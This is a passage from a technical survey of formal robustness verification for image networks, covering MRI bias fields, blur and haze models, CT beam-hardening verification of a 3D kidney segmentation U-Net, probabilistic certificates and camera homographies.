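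*Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues, 2021) introduced the encoding. The paper's tool, VeriNetBF, adds it to an existing verifier, VeriNet, along with GPU support, a preliminary round of symbolic propagation, and input-range splitting. Splitting suits this problem because there are so few inputs that halving every range once gives at most $2^{16}$, or 65,536, boxes.

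Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues report that VeriNetBF can analyse networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs. They trained their networks on CIFAR-10, the much larger photograph collection ImageNet, and NYU fastMRI, a collection of MRI data. Although the tool can process networks that large, its bounds on them may still be too loose to certify many images.

*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) reports success rates on a bias-field benchmark contributed by the VeriNet team. The benchmark uses a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight convolutional layers. Including the bias-field layer, each network has about 45,000 units and 363,000 parameters. The 16 bias-field coefficients vary with $\epsilon = 0.06$, and each of the 72 queries had a five-minute limit. The team's description places the classifier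 directly after the bias-field layer and mentions no clipping.

| Tool | Robust, not refuted | Counterexamples | Wrong answers | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 69 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| VeriNet | 69 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| MN-BaB | 36 | 1 | 0 | 35 |
| Marabou | 27 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| nnenum | 4 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| CGDTest | 71 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| VeraPak | 71 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two tools with the highest counts, CGDTest and VeraPak, offer the weakest evidence. CGDTest's developers describe it as a testing algorithm that searches for counterexamples by gradient descent, and they describe nothing that would produce a proof. Both tools declared every image robust, including the one for which three other tools found a counterexample. The organisers accepted a claim of robustness unless another tool produced a valid counterexample, and at least 69 of the 72 images were robust, so a tool could score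 well by declaring them all robust. CGDTest finished with 731 points to alpha-beta-CROWN's 736, despite a 100-point penalty for its wrong answer.

Alpha-beta-CROWN and VeriNet, which do construct proofs, each decided 70 of the 72 queries. In the same competition, alpha-beta-CROWN decided only 32 of 72 queries on a CIFAR-10 network with a quarter as many units, where each pixel could vary independently and the time limit was also five minutes. The smaller number of inputs may not explain the whole difference, because the pixel benchmark was deliberately difficult. Its radius was set for each image, at up to 70% of the smallest noise found to fool the network. The bias-field benchmark used one value of $\epsilon$ throughout.

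Having few inputs doesn't ensure that a tool can prove robustness. All seven tools received the same 16 coefficients, yet nnenum proved only four images robust. Neither nnenum nor Marabou used a graphics processor, but MN-BaB did and still left nearly half the queries undecided.

### Training a network against bias fields

A network trained in the usual way may be fragile, or robust but hard to verify. Henriksen and Lomuscio address both problems by computing the verifier's bounds during training and penalising the network when they are poor. For an image with correct label $l$, their robustness loss is

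$$L_{\mathrm{rob}} = \sum_{i \ne l}\; \max_{k \in K}\; \max\bigl(0,\; f(G(x_0,k))_i - f(G(x_0,k))_l\bigr)$$

Each term measures how far a wrong class can overtake the correct one under the worst field in the range. Training can't compute that maximum exactly, so it uses an upper bound. The bound is zero once the verifier can prove the image robust, so it then stops affecting training on that image. The total loss is the ordinary classification loss plus $\alpha$ times this bound. Images that the network already misclassifies contribute only the classification loss.

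The bound can be computed in two ways. Both finish with the backward form of symbolic propagation used in CROWN, which needs a range for the input of every ReLU. One method computes those ranges by interval propagation, and the other by forward symbolic propagation. The interval method takes less computation, but it drops the shared coefficients at the first layer, as shown in Theorem 2 for a brightness shift.

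Each network trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) without the robustness loss. Over the next 100 epochs, the perturbation grew evenly from zero to its full size, and training then continued at lower learning rates. The photographs came from CIFAR-10. The medical data were 7,023 brain MRI slices of 128 by 128 pixels, in four classes. The MRI network had 17 million parameters and 311,000 ReLUs.

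The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for the medium-sized CIFAR-10 network and the MRI network. "Interval" and "symbolic" refer to the bounds used in training. Henriksen and Lomuscio evaluated all the networks with the symbolic method.

| $\epsilon$ as listed | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, interval | CIFAR-10, symbolic | MRI, ordinary | MRI, interval | MRI, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
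| 1 | 65.7 | 77.8 | 81.3 | 97.7 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
| 5 | 41.2 | 71.3 | 78.5 | 89.2 | 95.6 | 96.6 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 64.9 | 75.1 | 17.4 | 92.1 | 96.1 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 49.6 | 70.2 | 1.4 | 71.2 | 94.0 |
| 40 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 62.9 | 0.0 | 44.3 | 96.6 |

The abstract reports up to 31% higher certified robustness for the symbolic method. This is the difference in percentage points on CIFAR-10 at the largest perturbation, where certified accuracy was 66.1% for the symbolic method and 35.2% for the other method, each with its best choice of $\alpha$. The symbolic method therefore nearly doubled certified accuracy. The gap on MRI scans was larger than the abstract's figure, at 52 points for the largest perturbation.

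Interval training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images much more than symbolic training did. On CIFAR-10, this accuracy was 82.9% before robust training. At the largest perturbation and with $\alpha = 1$, it fell to 76.6% with symbolic bounds and 46.3% with interval bounds. On MRI, it fell from 97.8% to 97.4% and 87.4%, respectively. This is probably because interval bounds include images that no smooth field could produce, and making the network robust to them lowers its accuracy. At the smallest perturbation the effect was slight, and the interval method did slightly better on MRI.

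Training with symbolic bounds takes longer than ordinary training or training with interval bounds. For the medium CIFAR-10 network, an epoch took about 30 seconds with ordinary training, 97 to 137 seconds with interval bounds and 253 to 273 seconds with symbolic bounds. For the largest CIFAR-10 network, which has 230,000 ReLUs, an epoch took 31, 149 and 703 seconds respectively. Symbolic training is practical only because the number of inputs is low.

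The size of these perturbations is unclear because Henriksen and Lomuscio list $\epsilon$ as 1 to 40 without giving a scale, and a literal value of 40 would allow negative brightness. If the numbers are percentages, the largest setting lets the field range from 0.2 to 1.8 in the bottom right corner. If they are grey levels out of 255, it ranges only from about 0.69 to 1.31. The comparison between the training methods holds either way, but the 96.6% for MRI is much more impressive if the numbers are percentages.

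The evaluation used bounds without splitting, and Henriksen and Lomuscio report no search for counterexamples. The table therefore cannot show whether robust training made the networks more robust or only easier to verify.

### A separate range for every pixel

In the NNV tutorial's bias-field example, VeriVITAL multiplies the scan by the lowest and highest field values for each pixel and passes the two resulting images to ImageStar, NNV's format for sets of images. The set then contains every image whose pixels lie between those two, in any combination. This is the interval hull of the bias-field images, so it also includes images that no smooth bias field could produce.

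Suppose two neighbouring pixels near the bottom right corner of a 128 by 128 scan both have brightness 0.5, and $\epsilon = 0.06$. The hull allows one to be at its brightest while the other is at its darkest, a difference of 0.12, or about 31 grey levels. Under any cubic field within the polynomial limits above, they can differ by at most about 0.0004, a tenth of a grey level. The hull therefore includes checkerboard patterns in which neighbouring pixels differ by over 300 times more than the field allows.

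The example is still sound, but a certificate is harder to obtain and a counterexample may be one of the checkerboards.

NNV could represent the smooth field without this loss because it can store a set of images as a star set, which is a centre image plus weighted direction images, with linear constraints on the weights. For the polynomial field, the centre is the original scan, each direction is the scan multiplied by one of the 16 powers of position, and the weights are the changes in the coefficients.

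Before the full analysis, VeriVITAL recommends quickly checking whether the network correctly classifies the original scan, and then the darkest and brightest images in the set. With a polynomial field, the model can produce both extremes. All the powers of position are non-negative, so setting every coefficient to its lowest value makes every pixel as dark as the model allows, and setting every coefficient to its highest value makes every pixel as bright as it allows. Misclassifying either image is therefore a real counterexample, though misclassifying another image in the hull might not be.

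The tutorial treats gamma correction in the same way. Gamma correction raises each pixel to a power $\gamma$, which models differences in display settings or scanner calibration. If $\gamma$ varies from 0.8 to 1.25, a pixel of 0.5 ranges from 0.42 to 0.57, and a pixel of 0.4 from 0.32 to 0.48. These ranges overlap, so the hull contains images in which the darker pixel becomes the brighter one, although raising both to the same power never reverses their order.

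The third example, random noise from the electronics, is better modelled with a separate range for each pixel, because the noise in one pixel is largely unrelated to the noise in the next. The range is still a modelling choice, since Gaussian noise has no strict maximum.

### Haze, contrast and blur on the road

On the road, single-parameter models are more common than polynomial fields. Lower contrast has the same form as the haze formula from *DeepCert*. Substituting $k = 1 - c$ into the contrast formula above gives

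$$(1-k)\,x_0 + k\mu$$

so reducing contrast is the same as adding fog of a particular grey. Raising contrast corresponds to a negative $k$.

Blur is different because each new pixel depends on its neighbours. It is usually described as a convolution, in which a small table of weights, called a kernel, slides over the image, and each new pixel is the weighted sum of the old pixels beneath the kernel. In a 3 by 3 box blur, all nine weights are 1/9. For a camera that shakes along a 45-degree diagonal, the three weights on that diagonal are 1/3 and the others are 0. The weights sum to 1, which preserves overall brightness.

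Paterson and colleagues modelled haze, contrast and blur in *DeepCert*, but formally verified only haze. They tested contrast and blur empirically, according to Brückner and Lomuscio's *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (2025).

An earlier method for blur, which Brückner and Lomuscio attribute to Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, bounds each new pixel by the darkest and brightest pixels in the neighbourhood that the kernel covers. These bounds hold for every kernel of that size with weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, but they ignore how the new pixels depend on one another. Even with 3 by 3 kernels, the method certified only 0% to 30% of images on small classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

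Brückner and Lomuscio instead choose one kind of blur and vary its strength $z$ from 0 to 1. At $z = 0$ the kernel leaves the image unchanged, and at $z = 1$ it applies the full blur. Each weight changes linearly with $z$. For the diagonal shake, the central weight falls from 1 to 1/3, so it equals $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}z$. The other two weights on the diagonal rise from 0 to 1/3, so each equals $\tfrac{1}{3}z$. The remaining six stay at 0.

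Suppose the central pixel has brightness 0.9, its two neighbours on the diagonal have 0.6 and 0.3, and the darkest pixel in the 3 by 3 neighbourhood has 0.1. The new central pixel is

$$0.9\left(1 - \tfrac{2}{3}z\right) + 0.6\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}z + 0.3\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}z = 0.9 - 0.3z$$

The pixel's brightness falls from 0.9 to 0.6 as the blur increases. The earlier method would give the pixel a range from 0.1 to 0.9, independent of its neighbours.

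The same calculation for the whole image takes two ordinary convolutions. If the kernel is $Az + B$, where $A$ and $B$ are tables of fixed numbers, then convolving the image $x_0$ with it gives

$$x_0 * (Az + B) = (x_0 * A)\,z + x_0 * B$$

A new first layer has $x_0 * A$ as its weights and $x_0 * B$ as its biases. Its only input is $z$, whatever the kernel size, so the verifier can easily split the range of $z$.

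Brückner and Lomuscio certified a majority of the properties they tried for small kernels and low strengths, and some at large sizes and strengths. The earlier method certified none on the same networks. Part of that difference comes from the much smaller perturbation set, since a certificate for diagonal shake doesn't cover box blur, let alone every kernel of that size. The rest comes from keeping the coupling, but the comparison doesn't measure the two effects separately. The narrower set also makes counterexamples easier for an engineer to interpret, such as a failure at $z = 0.4$ under diagonal shake.

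Still, the strength $z$ isn't quite the strength of a physical shake. Because the kernel moves in a straight line from no blur to full blur, the altered image is

$$(1-z)\,x_0 + z\,(x_0 * P)$$

where $P$ is the full blur kernel. Halfway along, the result is a sharp image overlaid with a blurred copy. A camera that shook half as far would produce a shorter streak with no sharp copy underneath. To cover shorter streaks as well, one can run a separate query for each kernel length. The lengths have to be odd, because an even-sized kernel has no central pixel and so no exact setting for "no blur".

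### Which models are exactly linear

Haze, lower contrast and this kind of blur each move the image along a straight line towards a fixed target, which is a fog colour, a grey and a blurred copy respectively. A single layer can represent each of these changes exactly. The more usual model of an out-of-focus lens is Gaussian blur, whose weights follow a bell curve. When the curve's width $\sigma$ is the parameter, each weight depends on $\sigma$ through an exponential and a division, so a linear layer cannot reproduce the blur.

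| Change | Parameter | Exactly linear? | Can it leave the range 0 to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial bias field | Up to 32 coefficients | Yes, before clipping | Yes |
| Bias field from control points | Grid of values on a logarithmic scale | No | Yes |
| Gamma correction | Power $\gamma$ | No | No |
| Uniform haze | Density $k$ | Yes | No |
| Contrast around a fixed grey | Factor $c$ | Yes, before clipping | Only if $c$ exceeds 1 |
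| Blend with a blurred copy | Strength $z$ | Yes | No |
| Gaussian blur | Width $\sigma$ | No | No |

A nonlinear model can still keep its parameter as the verifier's input. The front end encloses each pixel's curve between two straight lines, as Durand and colleagues do for camera rotation. For a pixel of value 0.5 under gamma correction, two parallel lines 0.006 apart, or about 1.5 grey levels, contain the curve for $\gamma$ from 0.8 to 1.25. The separate range for the same pixel is 39 grey levels wide. Halving the range of $\gamma$ cuts the gap between the lines to roughly a quarter. The approximation itself can therefore add little looseness, and most of the looseness in the tutorial's gamma example comes from dropping $\gamma$.

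Combining two linear models can also make the result non-linear. If haze of density $k$ covers an image with blur of strength $z$, the formula contains the product $kz$. A verifier that accepts only linear layers would have to approximate this product or hold $k$ or $z$ constant. The multiplicative and additive bias fields can be combined without this problem because their coefficients never multiply each other.

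### Shadows and distant fog

These formulas are convenient partly because they simplify the scene. Henriksen and Lomuscio use bias fields for photographs as well as MRI, to model smooth lighting changes. A third-order polynomial can describe light that fades gently across a sign, but not the edge of a shadow. On a 32 by 32 image with $\epsilon = 0.06$, the field can change by at most about 0.003 between adjacent pixels, while the shadow of a tree or lamp post can halve the brightness over one or two pixels. A higher-order polynomial would allow steeper changes but would have more coefficients, with 25 of each kind at fourth order.

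Uniform haze ignores distance. Real fog thickens with the amount of air between the camera and the object, and in a standard model the density at distance $d$ is

$$k = 1 - e^{-\beta d}$$

where $\beta$ describes how thick the fog is. If fog hides 30% of a sign 20 metres away, it hides 83% of a building 100 metres away. The uniform formula would fade both by 30%. This makes little difference in a tight crop of a flat sign, where almost everything is at the same distance, but it matters in a picture of the whole road. The distance-based model still has only one unknown, $\beta$, yet it needs a depth for every pixel, and each pixel then follows its own curve as $\beta$ changes.

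## CT physics and the verification of 3D organ segmentation

The classifiers in the previous sections give one answer for a whole image, but a doctor planning radiotherapy needs the outline of each organ so that the beam can avoid it. A segmentation network draws the outline by labelling every voxel (the 3D counterpart of a pixel) as organ or background. *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars* (Stuart and Duggirala, 2025) verifies such a network on kidneys in computed tomography (CT) scans.

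### Counting the voxels that change

A scan of 32 by 32 by 32 voxels has 32,768 labels. A verifier could demand that none of them changes, but then a single voxel on the kidney's edge would fail the whole scan. Stuart and Duggirala count the changes instead. They call a voxel fragile if at least one image in the perturbation set gives it a different label from the one it has in the original scan. The fragility of the network on that set is

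$$\text{fragility} = \frac{\text{number of fragile voxels}}{\text{number of voxels labelled kidney in the original scan}}$$

Fragility is measured relative to the number of voxels labeled as the organ because organs are small. In one test scan, the network labels about 77 voxels as kidney, or 0.2% of the total. If it stopped labeling any of them as kidney, 99.8% of all labels would be unchanged, but the fragility would be 1. Fragility can exceed 1 if the network relabels enough background voxels as kidney.

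Fragility compares the network with itself, so a network that is consistently wrong scores a perfect 0. It also ignores where the changes are. If 77 voxels formed a ball, its radius would be about 2.6 voxels, and removing a third of a voxel all around the surface would reduce the volume by about a third. A fragility of 0.33 could mean a thin layer like this is lost, or that a whole piece of the kidney is missing.

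### How beam hardening darkens a scan

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and computes how strongly each voxel absorbs them. The photons have different energies, and tissue absorbs the low-energy ones more readily. The share of high-energy photons therefore rises as the beam goes deeper, an effect called beam hardening.

Suppose tissue absorbs half of the photons at a rate of 0.4 per centimetre and the other half at 0.2. After 1 cm, 74.5% of the photons remain, which corresponds to an average rate of 0.295. After 20 cm, 0.93% remain, which corresponds to an average rate of 0.234. A reconstruction based on a single photon energy would therefore give the tissue on the longer path a 21% lower absorption rate. Rays through the middle of the body travel furthest, so the middle of the image comes out too dark. This is the cupping effect, and Stuart and Duggirala note that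 methods to correct it have long existed.

Their domain model subtracts a fixed pattern from the scan:

$$G(x_0, k) = x_0 - k\,g$$

The pattern $g$ is 1 at the centre of a slice and falls evenly to 0 at the edges, and $k$ is the loss of intensity at the centre. Intensities typically run from 0 to 255. If two voxels start at 150 and $k = 50$, the one at the centre drops to 100 and the one halfway to the edge drops to 125. Since every voxel shares the same $k$, a voxel halfway to the edge always loses half as much as one at the centre.

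The model is physically crude. It centres the dark area on the image rather than the body, and it doesn't compute what happens along each ray. In every run that finished, it also darkened only one of the 32 slices. A real scanner would darken neighbouring slices by similar amounts, because they cut through nearly the same anatomy.

Stuart and Duggirala also test a darkening model that gives each voxel brighter than a threshold its own weight instead of a shared parameter, so one voxel can darken while its neighbour does not. They describe a reduction "by a factor of" at most 0.005 to 0.015, which could be read as a small change. However, in their worked example a voxel of 200 ends up between 0 and 1, and their encoding first sets the selected voxels to 0. On that reading, the model turns bright voxels almost black, and the set excludes the original scan. An attacker could make such a change,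 but it could not come from beam hardening, which darkens neighbouring voxels together.

### A star set on its way through the network

Both models fit into a star set. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define it in general as all images of the form

$$x = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i v_i \quad\text{with}\quad P\alpha \le q$$

where $c$ is the centre, the $v_i$ are the direction images, and the matrix $P$ and vector $q$ hold the linear constraints on the weights $\alpha_i$. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) used such sets for flat images, and Stuart and Duggirala extend them to volumes under the name TensorStars. For beam hardening, the centre is the original scan and there is one direction, $-g$, whose weight is $k$. For darkening, there is one direction per selected voxel, with a 1 at that voxel and 0 everywhere else.

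The network is a U-Net, the standard design for medical segmentation. It shrinks the scan in stages to detect features, then enlarges the result in stages until it has a score for every voxel. The verifier passes the star through each layer.

A convolution is linear apart from its constant bias, so the verifier applies it to the centre and to each direction separately and adds the bias only to the centre. The constraints on the weights of the directions don't change, and the new star contains exactly the convolved images. The same holds for the layers that enlarge the image, which copy each voxel into a block of voxels using fixed weights.

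At a ReLU, the verifier needs the lowest and highest value that each voxel can take, and it finds them by solving two linear programs over the weights. If both are positive, the ReLU changes nothing. If both are negative, the verifier sets the voxel to 0 in the centre and in every direction. Otherwise it has to approximate. In an example from the paper, a voxel has the value $-1 + \alpha$ with $\alpha$ between −2 and 2, so it ranges from −3 to 1. The verifier erases that voxel from the star and adds a new direction for it, with a new weight $\beta$ and the constraints

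$$\beta \ge 0, \qquad \beta \ge \alpha - 1, \qquad \beta \le \frac{\alpha + 2}{4}$$

These constraints form a triangle around the ReLU's true graph. They bound $\beta$ in terms of $\alpha$, which preserves part of the coupling, but the star gains one direction and three constraints for every voxel whose range crosses zero.

A skip connection joins a copy of the features from an early stage to those of a later one, which restores detail lost in downsampling. The late features have passed through more ReLUs, so their star has more directions. To join the two stars, the verifier can either keep the weights they share and fill the early star's missing directions with zeros, or rename the early star's weights and treat them as new, unrelated ones.

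Renaming discards the link between two copies of the same voxel. Suppose a voxel has the value $\alpha$ in both copies, with $\alpha$ between −2 and 2, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. With shared weights the result is exactly 0, but after renaming it could be anything from −4 to 4. Both methods are sound. Stuart and Duggirala chose renaming to save computation, because keeping the weights shared produced many directions that were zero throughout. Their verifier therefore loses, at each skip connection, the constraint that a single value of $k$ darkened everything. The loss of precision was small in their tests, where no completed run left more than three voxels undecided, but the ranges in those tests were very narrow.

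Finally, the verifier computes the range of each voxel's score. If the whole range lies on one side of the decision threshold, the voxel gets the same label for every image in the set. If the range contains the threshold, the voxel is undecided. The voxels whose labels certainly change give a lower bound on the fragility, and adding the undecided ones gives an upper bound.

### The kidney results

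Stuart and Duggirala trained the U-Net on 30 cases from KiTS, a public collection of kidney CT scans, after reducing each scan to 32 voxels a side. They removed the pooling layers and used only ReLUs, about 460,000 in total. For beam hardening, they let $k$ vary from 50 to 51 in a single slice.

| Scan | Labels certain to change | Undecided | Fragility | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 18 | 1 | 0.11 | 18 h 1 min |
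| 36 | 27 | 1 | 0.19 | 83 h 31 min |
| 37 | 25 | 0 | 0.33 | 15 h 12 min |

The published kidney voxel counts don't quite fit these figures. For scan 36, the paper lists 151 voxels in one run and 125 in another, although both numbers should describe the same unaltered scan. The fragility of 0.19 matches 28 voxels out of 151, but 28 out of 125 would give 0.22.

A range of 50 to 51 is very narrow and excludes the original scan, where $k$ is 0. The perturbation set is practically one image, darkened by a fifth of the intensity scale, with an uncertainty of one unit. All 18 labels that are certain to change on scan 35 are already wrong at $k = 50$, so running the network once on that image would have revealed them. The 18 hours of computation add a proof that at most one more label changes anywhere between 50 and 51.

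The network is still notably sensitive. Darkening one slice, about 3% of the scan, changed labels in several slices because the 3D convolutions combine each slice with its neighbours.

When Stuart and Duggirala widened the range to between 50 and 150 and applied it to slices 8 to 12, the verifier ran out of memory for all three scans on a machine with 256 GB. Because they widened the range and added slices in the same test, the result doesn't show which change caused the failure.

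### Why one weight did not make the proof cheap

Having few inputs made verification much easier for the bias fields in the previous section. Here the number of inputs hardly predicts the runtime, as four runs on scan 36 show. The patch in the last row is a small block of voxels whose intensity can range from 100 to 102.

| Perturbation | Directions at the start | Directions at the end | Runtime |
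|---|---|---|---|
| Darkening above 240, factor 0.005 | 1 | 33 | 44 min |
| Darkening above 200, factor 0.015 | 6 | 518 | 14 h 47 min |
| Beam hardening, 50 to 51 | 1 | 1,278 | 83 h 31 min |
| Patch of size 3 | 3 | 1,118 | 159 h 7 min |

The first and third runs both start with one direction, but the darkening changes a single voxel, while the beam-hardening pattern changes nearly a whole slice. Changing more voxels pushes more ReLUs across zero, and each of those ReLUs adds a direction.

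Every run requires about 920,000 linear programs, two for each of 460,000 ReLUs, regardless of the perturbation. Each program had at most a few dozen weights in the darkening run, but some had over a thousand weights in the beam-hardening run. Stuart and Duggirala moved the convolutions to a graphics processor and spread the linear programs over 32 processor cores, which made eleven test runs about 11 times faster on average. The runtimes in the table include this speedup.

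Memory use grows the same way, because every direction is a full set of feature images. If a layer has 32 channels at full resolution, one direction takes about 8 MB, and 1,278 directions take about 11 GB. Around 30,000 directions would fill the machine's 256 GB, and that is less than 7% of the number of ReLUs in the network.

The method needs so much computation largely because it treats a star with a single shared weight like any other star. As $k$ varies, each voxel's score is piecewise linear and bends only where some ReLU's input changes sign. A verifier could move from one bend to the next and obtain the exact answer without solving any linear programs. The 1,278 final directions suggest that only a thousand or so ReLU inputs can change sign for $k$ between 50 and 51. The verifier would then need perhaps a few thousand runs of the network, which a graphics processor can finish in minutes,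 and its memory use would not grow with the range of $k$. Stuart and Duggirala didn't try this, nor did they split the range.

Stuart and Duggirala tried alpha-beta-CROWN, but it could not handle their 3D U-Net, and its developers confirmed that they had never tested it on 3D inputs. For clinical use, Stuart and Duggirala aim to handle scans of 512 voxels a side, which they estimate would require a speed-up of at least a thousand times. Such a scan has 4,096 times as many voxels as theirs, so the speed-up would have to be more than a thousand times even if running time grew only in proportion to the number of voxels.

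### Was it the first, and does the standard format fall short?

Stuart and Duggirala call their paper the first on robustness verification for neural networks in medical imaging, but that is wrong as worded. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* included networks trained on fastMRI data in 2021, and Henriksen and Lomuscio verified a classifier of brain scans in 2023. The claim might still hold for segmentation, since those networks were classifiers.

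Others also claimed to be first in medical segmentation. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) described its statistical certificates as the first attempt to certify such models. *Generative Neural Network Verification in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Johnson, Oguz and colleagues, 2024), a poster from Vanderbilt University, announced the first formal verification of medical segmentation. It covered multiple sclerosis lesions in 3D MRI scans and promised worst-case guarantees under "different adversarial transformations".

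The bias fields and contrast changes from the previous section would fit naturally there, but the poster doesn't name the transformations or give any results. It can therefore establish a date, but not how well the method works. The kidney study does report its runtimes and failures, and it may well be the first sound verification of a 3D segmentation network under a model of a CT artefact.

The same Vanderbilt group develops NNV, whose latest version includes a 3D star set called VolumeStar. VeriVITAL recommends it for MRI and CT volumes, but the example gives every voxel an independent range of ±0.01 and does not model scanner physics. Tumlin and colleagues tested VolumeStar on four-frame videos of handwritten digits. VolumeStar verified 7 out of 10 at every noise level, in under 40 seconds on average, and left the other 3 undecided. For medical segmentation they use a statistical method,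 because the output is too large for exact verification.

Verification tools read properties from files in a common format, VNN-LIB. Stuart and Duggirala also argue that this format cannot express beam hardening, because the changes in different voxels depend on a common variable. This is true only if the network's input has to be the voxels. Since $x_0 - kg$ is linear in $k$, a layer added in front of the network can compute it, as in the bias-field benchmark of the 2022 competition. The file then only has to state that the single input, $k$, lies between 50 and 51, which any version of the format can do.

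The real obstacle was the tools. An extra layer doesn't help if the verifier cannot process 3D convolutions and skip connections at this size.

### Certificates from random samples

Laousy and colleagues avoided that obstacle with randomised smoothing, which treats the network as a black box. They add Gaussian noise to the image 100 times, remove it each time with a ready-made diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into pictures), and segment the result. Each pixel then takes a vote. If the procedure cannot establish that the leading label has a probability above 75%, the pixel abstains. For all other pixels, the label is the same for every perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to

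$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75) \approx 0.67\,\sigma$$

With many thousands of pixels, some votes would be misleading by chance, so the procedure corrects for the number of tests. This gives 99.9% confidence in the result for the whole image.

They measured quality by the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and the true region divided by the sum of their sizes. A score of 1 is perfect. The test data came from three collections of chest X-rays, one of skin lesions and one of colonoscopy images. These are the certified scores on the JSRT chest X-rays, for the best of three networks:

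| Noise $\sigma$ | Radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles | Pixels abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 8% |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 12% |

Smoothing without the diffusion model, using a network trained on noise of 0.25, did slightly better at the lowest noise level but failed at the highest, scoring only 0.07 for the lungs. Scores fall most for the clavicles, which are thin, because the denoiser blurs fine edges. The reported scores are inflated because they exclude pixels where the method abstains, and these cluster around such edges.

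The radii are also small for X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, brightening the whole image by one grey level is a perturbation of length 2.0, three times the largest certified radius. The certificate covers larger changes to a few pixels, but a change of exposure or a bias field affects every pixel.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal inference to certify the original network instead of a smoothed one. Conformal inference measures prediction errors on a calibration sample and uses them to bound the error on new cases.

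The method first draws 4,000 perturbed versions of the image at random, runs the network on each, and compresses the outputs to their main directions of variation. The set of all weighted averages of these outputs is a first guess at what the network can produce. The method then draws another 8,000 versions. For each, a step called the clipping block finds the point in the guessed set nearest to the network's output, and the distance between them is the error score. The method then enlarges the set by the second-largest of the 8,000 errors. A pixel counts as robust if its label is the same throughout the enlarged set.

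With 99.7% confidence, the output for a newly drawn perturbation has at least a 99.9% probability of lying in the set. If more than 0.1% of perturbations had errors larger than the chosen one, 8,000 draws would contain over eight of them on average. The chance of seeing at most one would then be about 0.3%, which gives the 99.7% confidence. The set covers the scores of all pixels jointly, so a larger image doesn't weaken the guarantee.

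| Data | Image size | Parameters | Average runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 512 × 512 | 14.8 million | 5.6 min |
| OCTA-500 (blood vessels of the retina) | 304 × 304 | 5.5 million | 9.8 min |
| CamVid (street scenes) | 720 × 960, colour | 12.5 million | 18.3 min |

According to NNV's *Semantic Segmentation*, a tutorial page, alpha-beta-CROWN and NNV's star sets ran out of memory on these models. The page also compares methods on a larger street-scene network, where the conformal method left under 0.08% of pixels uncertified and a smoothing method left 7% to 39%. These percentages are not directly comparable because the methods give different guarantees. Smoothing covers every perturbation within its radius at the stated confidence. The conformal guarantee covers a randomly drawn perturbation and, on this network, allows one in a hundred to fail, and an attacker would look for those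 failures.

Random sampling is also a problem when certifying robustness to scanner artefacts. Hashemi and colleagues perturb the lung X-rays within a Euclidean ball, the retinal images within an L-infinity ball, and both with a darkening model that gives each selected pixel its own weight. Random draws from a ball in 262,144 dimensions look like faint static. The ball also contains smooth bias fields, but the chance of drawing anything close to one is practically zero. The certificate could therefore hold even if the network failed under every bias field in the ball.

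The method does not require such noise, though. Hashemi and colleagues define a perturbation as a weighted sum of arbitrary images, and the beam-hardening pattern could be one of them. With a single weight $k$ drawn uniformly between 50 and 150, 99.9% coverage would mean that the values of $k$ outside the guarantee have a total length of at most 0.1 intensity units. This is not a proof, but it is much closer to one than 99.9% coverage of a ball, and it covers the range on which verification with star sets ran out of memory.

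## Camera motion in front of flat signs and road markings

When a camera turns or moves, each pixel takes its brightness from a different part of the scene, whereas beam hardening and bias fields leave each point of a picture in place. The pixel's brightness isn't a linear function of the camera's angle, so Durand and colleagues enclose it between straight lines. To do this, they first need a formula for where each pixel's content came from.

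### From camera pose to homography

A pinhole camera is the standard model of a camera without lens distortion. It sends a scene point at $(X, Y, Z)$, where $Z$ is the distance straight ahead, to the pixel

$$u = x_c + f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad v = y_c + f\,\frac{Y}{Z}$$

Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $(x_c, y_c)$ is the image centre. All points along one ray land on the same pixel, so a picture alone doesn't determine their depth. If the surface is flat, the depth follows from the plane equation $n^\top \mathbf{X} + d = 0$, which every point $\mathbf{X}$ on the surface satisfies, where $n$ is the direction the plane faces and $d$ is its signed distance from the camera.

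A camera movement gives each point new coordinates $\mathbf{X}' = R\mathbf{X} + t$, with a rotation $R$ and a shift $t$. On the plane, $-n^\top \mathbf{X}/d$ equals 1, so multiplying $t$ by it changes nothing:

$$\mathbf{X}' = R\mathbf{X} - \frac{1}{d}\,t\,n^\top \mathbf{X} = \left(R - \frac{1}{d}\,t\,n^\top\right)\mathbf{X}$$

A single matrix now moves every point of the plane. If $K$ is the matrix that converts positions to pixels, the homography between the two pictures is

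$$H = K\left(R - \frac{1}{d}\,t\,n^\top\right)K^{-1}$$

The result has three coordinates, and dividing the first two by the third gives the new pixel position. This division produces the perspective effect and distinguishes a homography from affine changes such as in-plane rotation, scaling and shearing, which keep parallel lines parallel.

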